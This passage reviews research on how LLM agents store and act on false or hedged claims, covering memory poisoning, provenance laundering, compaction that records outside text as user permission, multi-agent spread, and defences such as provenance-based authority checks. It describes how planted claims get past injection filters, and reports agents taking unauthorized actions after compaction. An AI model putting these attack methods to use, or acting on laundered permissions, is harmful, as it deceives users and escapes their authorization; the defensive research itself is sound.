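Rewriting can remove both who made a claim and how unsure they were, and either loss could explain why an agent trusts the result. To test the two separately, Kwon skipped the memory tools and put notes directly into the context of an access-control agent. Kwon worded the notes seven ways, each time describing Alice as an administrator, although she was a viewer, the lowest level. The agent could grant each of her requests, deny it, or escalate it if it couldn't determine her clearance. The table shows the share of requests that it wrongly granted under five of the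 wordings.

| Note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, "a user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, credited to an official record | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "A user thinks" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

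The score of 0.81 appears five times because any agent that took Alice for an administrator would get that score on this test's mix of requests. The informative result is that flat statements reached this ceiling almost regardless of source, while hedged ones stayed well below it.

Kwon's results show that merely naming an ordinary speaker gives little protection if the statement itself sounds certain. The evidence is too narrow to support Kwon's broader conclusion that agents obey confidence and not source. An official source couldn't raise a rate that was already at its ceiling, and "a user" isn't an obviously bad source. None of the notes came from a known liar or someone with a poor record, and other models have discounted hints from such sources.

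Some hedges barely affect whether models grant a request. Four of the five models granted as many requests when told Alice was "reportedly" an administrator as when told she was one, and the fifth granted nearly as many. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the hedge when explaining these grants, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 explanations and still granted the request. Stronger models may do better, since GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings.

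Flat notes can also make models refuse requests they should approve, so the pattern isn't just a bias towards saying yes. When Kwon made Alice an administrator but wrote a flat note calling her a viewer, all three models tested denied every legitimate request. Adding "probably" to the note made Sonnet and Llama escalate the requests instead, but GPT-4o mini still denied them. Flat notes also had more influence than most hedged ones when the agent had to approve spending from a budget, although "probably" had little effect on three of the five models in that test.

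Four of the five agents acted the same way on the lightly worded remarks about Alice's promotion whether they read the original words or the memory tool's rewritten version. They already granted every request they could after reading the original remark, so rewriting it could not make them less careful. Only Sonnet was more careful when it read the original words.

### Outdated facts without an attacker

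A true remark can cause the same harm if it goes out of date. In another of Kwon's tests, someone mentioned Alice's promotion early in a session, the conversation moved on, and Alice later became a viewer again. When the session included that change, both memory products recorded it and the agent granted none of her 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, both products kept the record of her promotion, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

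These rates correspond to 11 and 12 requests out of 16, so the products differ by one request. Kwon reports that the agent granted every request above Alice's real clearance, so the rates mostly reflect how many such requests the test included. The test used only four invented sessions per condition, so the rates can't show how often this happens in practice.

Rewriting also explains only part of the problem. A complete transcript would have contained the same outdated promotion, and no memory tool can record a correction it never receives. The stored wording could still matter. LangMem's note said Alice was promoted "last week", which makes the promotion look recent whenever someone reads it. Mem0's note gave an approximate date, but the agent trusted it just as much.

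### Agents that read in the background

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies claims that an agent picks up without its user seeing them. The experiments used OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that periodically check email, news or social feeds on their own. In the version tested, from January 2026, this background reading happened in the same session as the user's conversation, so a post the agent had read was still in the context when the user next asked for something.

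The agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, browsed a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The planted posts made false claims but gave no instructions. They recommended software versions with known security holes, promoted flawed financial products or discussed research papers that didn't exist. The researchers then gave the agents tasks in which relying on the false claim could cause mistakes.

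The posts were more convincing when a moderator had written them (authority) or when every comment agreed with them (consensus). Consensus mattered more. A single doubtful comment sharply reduced the influence of a moderator's post, whereas an ordinary user's post still had considerable influence if all the comments agreed. The agent's written persona also mattered, and agents with a sceptical persona were the hardest to mislead.

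The study's best-known figures are three maximums, each from a different test.

| Maximum | What it measures | Conditions | Under other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Misled in the same session | "Bold" persona, both social cues | 47% averaged over five personas, 17% for the sceptical one |
| 91% | False claim saved to long-term memory | User asks the agent to review the session and save useful findings | 27% after a casual hint, 0% with no request |
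| 76% | Misled in a new session | Same explicit request, no web search | 42% with web search, 18% after a casual hint |

All three results come from tests in which the agent went straight to the planted post. When that post was one of 20 in a feed, the agents saved its claim in at most 29% of runs and were misled in a new session in at most 18%. These rates are probably better guides to ordinary browsing, although asking an agent to save everything useful is a normal request.

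Whether a claim misled the agent in a new session depended mainly on whether it had been saved. No agent was misled in a new session if the user hadn't asked it to save anything. Dividing the share misled by the share saved suggests that, without web search, a saved claim misled the agent about 60% to 80% of the time. The main results don't separate notes that named the forum from notes that didn't, so they can't show how much of this influence depended on losing the source.

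### Outside text credited to the user

Sometimes a rewrite makes a claim seem to come from a more trustworthy source than it did. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had six small open models turn material from websites, emails and other tools into memories. In cases based on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, 96% to 100% of the memories presented the outside material as part of the user's history or habits. The models had instructions to write helpful memories but none to track how much to trust each source.

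These false histories didn't always cause immediate harm. With one model, 99% of the memories misrepresented the source, but only 8% of the later tasks ended in an unauthorized action. A test that counts only harmful actions would have made this memory look fairly safe.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) found the same kind of error in coding agents that had compacted their sessions. With five widely used tools, 87% to 100% of the summaries recorded outside text as the user's own standing permission. None did with four other tools, which track who or what produced each message. These false instructions were nearly as effective as real ones. Agents avoided a file in 98% of cases when the user had told them to, in 92% when outside text had been wrongly recorded as the user's instruction, and in 6% with no instruction.

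These results complicate Kwon's conclusion about sources. In one comparison, Dabirsiaghi's agents took an unauthorized action in 7 of 9 runs with a tool whose summaries wrongly credited the permission to the user. They never took it in 18 runs with two tools that didn't make this mistake. The tools also wrote their summaries differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Still, it makes sense that the source matters more for a permission than for a statement about Alice, because a user can authorize an action and a web page can't.

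### How closely this resembles the sleeper effect

Zhang and colleagues compare what happens in their agents to the human sleeper effect. That effect requires a persuasive message and a cue that makes the message less persuasive at first but loses its influence before the message does.

Agents easily meet the first requirement. Notes that flatly stated Alice's clearance were as effective as the test allowed. Unlike an argument a person remembers, a saved note keeps the same wording while it is stored.

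The second requirement holds only for some cues and models. "Probably" held back Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely and Qwen 2.5 only partly, while "reportedly" held back almost none of the models. Kwon's test also can't detect when a rumour backfires, because an agent that grants nothing scores zero whether it ignores the rumour or counts it against Alice.

In people, the effect usually appears when the cue comes after the message. The order may matter less for agents, because a model writing a summary has both in its context at once, but none of these studies varied the order.

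The biggest difference is in how the cue stops working. In people it probably fades over days or weeks, but in an agent a rewrite deletes it in one step. If a note would have influence m by itself and the caveat takes away d, then

influence before the rewrite = m − d

influence after the rewrite = m

The change can come minutes after the agent reads the remark, or never. Dabirsiaghi compacted 54 sessions five times in a row to see whether a false claim would grow stronger or weaker. After the first summary, no session gained or lost the claim, and its attribution changed in only two sessions. The claim's effect can still depend on the surrounding context. In much longer sessions, agents acted on a false permission less often, but they also acted less often on a real one.

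Reminding people of the source restores their discounting. Once the source has been deleted, an agent that has only the note about Alice can't be reminded of it unless the software kept the original conversation and the agent looks it up. Of the explanations offered for the effect in people, simple forgetting is the closest match.

Models may sometimes lose track of a source even when nothing has been deleted. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could tell their own earlier text from material supplied to them. They recognized their own text almost perfectly when the task demanded little memory, but after a delay they did slightly better with the supplied material. This is closer to human confusion about sources than deletion is, but it doesn't show that a discounted claim gains influence.

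When a person forgets that a message came from a bad source, they stop discounting it, so the message can regain at most the influence it would have had by itself. A summary that credits a stranger's text to the user can give that text even more influence, because the user is the strongest source available.

### Whether influence starts low and rises later

No study here demonstrates a sleeper effect in agents with the controls psychologists would require. Kwon showed that memory products can remove caveats and that agents respond more to claims without them, but in separate tests. The figures from *Explicit, Not Longer* allow a rough prediction of the combined effect if we assume that an agent always acts on a bare claim and never on a hedged one, and that severe compression drops 52% of claims of either kind.

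| | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged claim acted on | 0% | 28% |
| Bare claim acted on | 100% | 48% |

Influence would rise for hedged claims and fall for unhedged ones, the pattern psychologists look for in people. But this calculation assumes extreme compression and an ideally cautious agent. A longer summary would usually keep the hedge, so influence would not rise.

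Zhang and colleagues' figures of 47% misled in the same session and 76% in a new one aren't comparable, because the second comes from a different procedure in which the user explicitly asked the agent to save useful findings. With the next most explicit request, the figure for a new session was 42%. The tests across sessions also used only posts with a moderator's name and unanimous comments, which gave the agents little reason for doubt at first. A more informative test would have used posts with a doubtful comment, since that cue did reduce influence, and checked whether the doubt survived in memory.

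The closest case comes from Dabirsiaghi's six complete runs with a real coding tool. In each run, the agent first inspected outside instructions and refused to carry them out. After compaction and a neutral message from the user, it carried them out in three of the six runs. It did so in none of five control runs that lacked the false permission but were otherwise identical. A sixth control run was excluded because the agent acted before compaction. These numbers are small. If the false permission made no difference and three of the 11 runs would have ended this way anyway, all three would fall among the six by chance about 12% of the time.

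The content of the summaries makes a real effect more likely than the counts alone suggest. In the successful runs, the agent's refusal had usually disappeared while the false permission remained. In a follow-up experiment, the refusal survived in 44 of 50 summaries, and the agent took the action in only one run. Influence therefore did start low and rise in a few cases. But the agent lost its own earlier judgement as well as a fact about the source, and the summary added a permission the user never gave. A human sleeper effect involves neither the lost judgement nor the invented permission.

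A cleaner test would give an agent a hedged remark, ask a question that depends on it, compact the session and ask again. Other agents would receive the remark without the hedge, or no remark. The first question would have to go to a copy of the session, because otherwise the agent's cautious answer could end up in the summary and keep the summary cautious. The researchers would also need to save each summary to check whether the remark's influence rose only when the summary dropped the hedge.

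### Sleeper attacks are something else

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study "sleeper memory poisoning" in *Hidden in Memory*, in which an attacker uses outside material to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. The memory has no effect until the assistant retrieves it in a later conversation. GPT-5.5 stored such memories in up to 99.8% of tests. Once an assistant had retrieved one, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

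This influence also appears late, but because the memory isn't relevant at first, not because the assistant doubted it. A false note about where to send exported files has no effect while the user is asking for recipes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update their own memories and tools, makes the general point that stored material can have no influence for a time, then gain a stronger role when something brings it back into use.

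Asking a relevant question as soon as the assistant has stored the memory would distinguish a sleeper attack from a sleeper effect. In an attack, the false memory should already affect the answer, whereas in a sleeper effect the assistant should still discount the claim and start to rely on it only after losing the reason for doubt.

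## What durability implies for persuasion-based attacks and defences

Outside text can mislead an agent with commands or with claims. Prompt injection hides a command in material the agent reads for its work, such as an instruction on a web page to forward the user's email. Persuasion uses claims to change what the agent believes. A post describing a software library as unsafe contains no command, and the agent may have opened it because the user asked which library to use.

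Many security filters search incoming text for signs of a command, so they miss a post that only makes false claims. They can't block every claim either, because an agent reads web pages to learn from them, and a false claim about a library can look just like a true one.

Even a command can get past these filters if a memory tool first rewrites it as information. Xu and colleagues tested memories that Qwen2.5-14B had written from outside material. Attacks succeeded in 28 of 30 cases with no defence. A filter for injected prompts did not lower that number, because the rewriting had removed the wording that the filter detects. A broader content filter stopped most of these attacks but also blocked half of the legitimate actions, and it made no difference on another 30 cases with more indirect wording.

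Most experiments on lasting attacks plant an instruction or a false fact rather than an argument, so they are better evidence about what an agent does with a claim it has already accepted than about how often persuasive text gets it to accept one.

### Storage, retrieval and use

For a claim to cause harm in a later session, the agent or its memory software must store it, the software must load it again, and the agent must act on it. The chance of all three is

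P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved)

where the bar means "given that". Pulipaka and colleagues measured these rates for false memories about a user. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions, tested on later tasks related to the memory. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Used, if retrieved | Product |
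|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

The study's best-known figures, 60% to 89%, are the conditional rates in the fourth column. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn against reading such rates as the success rate of a whole attack. The two differ greatly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored a false memory but acted on most of those it found in its context.

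On unrelated tasks the risk is much lower: for GPT-5.5 it is 0.915 × 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.5%. But this depends on how the software picks memories. In these tests, a small language model chose the ones that seemed relevant. A similarity search that always returned the five closest matches retrieved the false memory in 98% to 99% of unrelated tasks, which would raise the risk for GPT-5.5 to about 12%.

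Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated success rates for the whole chain, which ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% across models on related tasks, somewhat below the products in the table. They measured the later stages on a common set of memories, including some that a given model might never have stored, so the products are too high if the memories that are easiest to plant are also the least likely to affect behaviour. One sign of this is that in all six models, memories meant to leak private data were among the hardest to plant, but agents acted on them more often than on any other kind.

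In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring both stages in the same runs. They planted false information in an agent's memory or in its skills, the saved procedures it loads for later tasks. The agents stored the information in 68.0% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 73.2% of those. The product of these rates, 49.8%, matches the overall success rate.

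### A stored claim gets more than one chance

A misleading sentence that affects only the current reply has one chance to do harm, but a stored one gets another chance with every request. If GPT-5.5 has stored a false memory, the chance of retrieving and using it in any one unrelated task is 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.69%. Over 50 such tasks, the chance that it does so at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.0169)^50 ≈ 57%

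This assumes that every memory is equally dangerous in every task. If some are harmless almost everywhere, the true figure is lower.

Li and colleagues took attacks that had reached storage but failed, and tried them again in a new session. Instructions planted in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory succeeded in 41.0% of cases at first, and the second attempt raised the total to 85.6%. Two independent attempts would have given about 65%, so the new session itself seems to have helped, perhaps because the agent relied more on its memory once the original conversation was gone. When the instructions were in skills, the total rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. A failed attack can therefore leave behind instructions that work in a later session, though a second attempt may add little.

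Where an agent stores false information also affects how long it lasts. When the information stayed in the conversation, attacks succeeded in 62.7% of cases at the next request and 40.7% by the twentieth interaction. When it was stored in skills, which reappear word for word each time, the rate fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%.

False information was also more effective than planted instructions, succeeding in 56% of cases compared with 33%, averaged over conversation, memory and skills. In one case, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deleted the wrong one because an attacker had supplied a false product number. The model had no knowledge of its own that contradicted the number. The user had asked for a deletion, so a filter that looks for actions the user didn't request would have let it through.

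A test that ends with the first request can miss nearly all of a model's vulnerability to false information. GPT-5.4 fell for false information in 0.7% of cases when the attack had to work within a single request, but in 51.3% when the information stayed in the conversation until the next request. The main benchmark uses simulated tools, but in a smaller experiment with a real coding agent, working files and web requests, attacks succeeded in about 40% of 150 cases for each of two models.

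### Spread between agents

Agents that work together can pass an influence on. Wang arranged four copies of GPT-4o mini in a line as planner, executor, specialist and validator, each with its own instructions and context. The planted text went only to the planner. Over 100 runs, the share of outputs that reflected it rose at every stage:

| Planner | Executor | Specialist | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
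| 40% | 47% | 72% | 75% |

(Wang's conference slides describe five agents and a rise from 25% to 75%, but the final paper reports these figures.)

At least one agent's output reflected the planted text in 78 runs. In 38 of those, the planner's output showed no sign of the text, and the influence first appeared in a later agent's output. Testing only the planner, which read the text, would have missed almost half the affected runs. The text could travel through shared records and tool calls as well as messages, so an agent could pass it on without showing any sign of it. All four roles used the same older model, so a team of different models might spread the text more or less.

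An influence can also spread within one agent. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that write new skills based on their experience with old ones. Deleting the harmful original skills restored little of the agents' lost performance, while deleting every skill descended from them restored more, though not all of it. Removing the note about the unsafe library may likewise achieve little if the agent has since used it to write a guide to choosing libraries. Someone would need a record of what the guide was based on to find it.

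### Stopping a claim from reaching memory

The earliest place to intervene is before the software saves anything. Pulipaka and colleagues added instructions not to save memories just because an outside document says to, and automatically refined the wording against attacks. Kimi K2.6 then stored 6.2% of false memories about a user's views and preferences, down from 95.0%, but the share rose to 64.6% after the attack adapted to the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either case. Models still saved things when users asked them to.

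The design of the memory system can also help. In another version, a separate program wrote the memories from the user's request and the agent's reply, without access to the document, so a false claim could be stored only if the reply repeated it. Storage of false memories fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a modest barrier to persuasion, because an agent that accepts an article's argument will probably repeat the conclusion in its reply.

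Li and colleagues compared three defences on four models. The best one used a second model to check incoming text and block unsafe additions to memory or skills. It roughly halved the average attack success rate, from 31.8% to 16.4%.

Instead of blocking a claim, a memory tool can also preserve its hedges, which rewriting often removes. When Kwon told the tool to do this, wrong decisions based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and statements that had been confident from the start stayed usable. However, agents passed 70% of the hearsay cases to a human, up from 35%. This defence also doesn't help when an attacker states a lie confidently, because there is no hedge to preserve.

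### Labels, distrust and a second source

If a false note is already in memory, the software can warn the agent about it. Kwon tested this with the access-control agent, again using notes that gave Alice too high a clearance. With no warning, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests. Kwon then added a remark that nobody had verified the clearance, and separately tested the remark on correct notes.

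| Model, with an "unverified" remark | False note: wrongly granted | Correct note: needlessly escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% |

The remark did nothing to stop wrong grants by GPT-4o mini and Qwen. It made the Claude models more careful with both correct and false notes. Both kinds of note carried the same remark, so it gave an agent no way to tell them apart.

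A stronger warning told agents that the note was unreliable, that they must not trust it, and that they must escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero in all five models, but the agents also escalated every request when the note was correct, because they had no other information on which to base a decision. Such an agent may still be the right choice for a rare and dangerous action, if a human is available to decide.

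The agents did much better with an independent source. When Kwon gave three models a directory showing Alice's real clearance, they made every decision correctly and escalated nothing needlessly. They followed the directory over the note even without a warning about the note, so the improvement came from the second source.

However, Kwon's directory was always right, whereas an attacker may be able to corrupt both sources. Most arguable claims also have no such directory. An agent that wants a second opinion on a software library will probably find more web pages, some of which may repeat the first. Models often give repeated text extra weight, so searching for confirmation could make a false claim more convincing.

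### Asking a model to check

Another defence has a model check an answer before anyone acts on it. Wang found that the check works better if the checking model hasn't seen the planted text. With a fresh context, the check reduced the share of affected answers by 20% to 79% across eight models, with a median of 36.5%. The figures for individual models are rough because each model had only 20 runs per condition. For GPT-4o mini, for example, the number of affected answers fell from 10 to 5.

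Models that checked themselves inside the original conversation had mixed results. The share of affected answers fell from 100% to 55% in Gemini 2.0 Flash and stayed at 75% in GPT-4o mini. It rose from 70% to 80% in Claude Sonnet 4, but that is a difference of two runs. Only GPT-4o mini was in both comparisons, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the fresh context.

A fresh check requires an extra model call, and it works less well on planted preferences, which tend to last, than on false facts. It is also harder to use against persuasion, because a checker that hasn't read an article may reject a conclusion that the article's evidence justifies, but one that has read it may find it just as convincing as the first model did.

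Wang got the best result by comparing outputs with clean reference outputs at each handoff between agents, which cut the share of affected final answers from 75% to zero in 100 runs. But the references must predate the contamination, and an agent doing new work has no earlier clean answer to compare with.

### Checking authority before an action

Xu and colleagues propose letting an agent keep outside claims but limiting what those claims can authorize. The surrounding software, not the model, records where each part of a memory came from. A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted source:

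authority(claim) ≤ the lowest authority among its sources

Suppose a memory combines the user's wish for weekly backups with a server address from a web page. The address has only the authority of a web page, however confidently the model words the memory. Before the agent acts, the software finds the memories that supplied the details of the action and compares their authority with the risk. Web content is enough for looking something up, but sending a message, buying something or changing a password requires a confirmation that the user actually gave.

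In the main tests, the software let through every action the user had confirmed and no unauthorized high-risk actions. The absence of unauthorized actions follows almost directly from the rule, so it mainly shows that the software matched memories to actions correctly. Both the source records and the checks mattered. When the memories described their sources in words but nothing checked them before an action, attacks on one small model succeeded in 97% of cases. When the software checked actions without a reliable record of sources, it blocked the attacks but also blocked all or nearly all legitimate actions.

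The design depends on accurate records. When 20% of the source records were missing, still no attacks got through, but only 81% of legitimate actions succeeded. When 10% of the user confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks got through. When 10% of actions were labelled as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks got through.

Requiring user confirmation protects an agent's actions from persuasion better than it protects its conclusions. If a web page supplies the account number for a payment, the software will ask the user to confirm it. But if an article convinces the agent that a good library is unsafe, the agent can recommend a worse one without doing anything that needs permission. The user may then approve the worse library on the agent's advice, so the attacker gets a genuine confirmation.

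### What a test of susceptibility should measure

A single question straight after a persuasive text is a poor test of its influence, because that influence can fade, survive or reappear at several points. To test how easily articles can turn an agent against a library, for example, researchers could give some agents a misleading article and others a neutral one of the same length, then compare the two groups at five points.

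| When to measure | What the measurement can reveal |
|---|---|
| Straight after reading | Whether there is an effect that could fade |
| After unrelated turns | Fading within the conversation, or a delayed effect |
| After compaction | Whether the summary kept the claim, and any doubt about it |
| In a new session, on a related task | Whether saved notes carry the influence |
| In a new session, on an unrelated task | Whether the influence reaches other work |

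The first measurement can't replace the second, because planted text sometimes takes effect only later, as in some of Wang's tests. Each measurement should use a separate copy of the agent so that earlier answers don't affect later ones.

At each point, the researchers should ask for the agent's opinion of the library and have it write a program that could use the library. Either result alone could mislead, as in the relapse test, where many agents accepted an argument and then went back to their old behaviour. Measuring whether the agent finishes its work can't replace these tests. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash completed 65% and 66% of users' tasks while under attack, but the attacks succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini and 11% against Qwen.

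The researchers should also save the agent's notes. If the influence disappears, they can use the notes to check whether the software never stored the claim, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it without the agent using it. If the influence survives, they can edit the notes to test whether the notes are sustaining it. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which agents relied less on a claim after researchers edited what the agents had written about it.

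Testing on one task isn't enough. With the same model and the same kinds of planted text, Wang found an effect in 28% of runs when the agent recommended code and in 99% when it analysed security problems. Detecting rare effects also takes many runs. If the true rate on unrelated tasks is 1.5%, as the product for GPT-5.5 suggests, 100 runs would show no effect about 22% of the time. It takes about 200 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once.

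A test of a defence needs sound articles as well as misleading ones. An agent that ignored everything it read would score perfectly on the misleading articles, but it would also keep using a library after reading a correct warning about a security hole in it.
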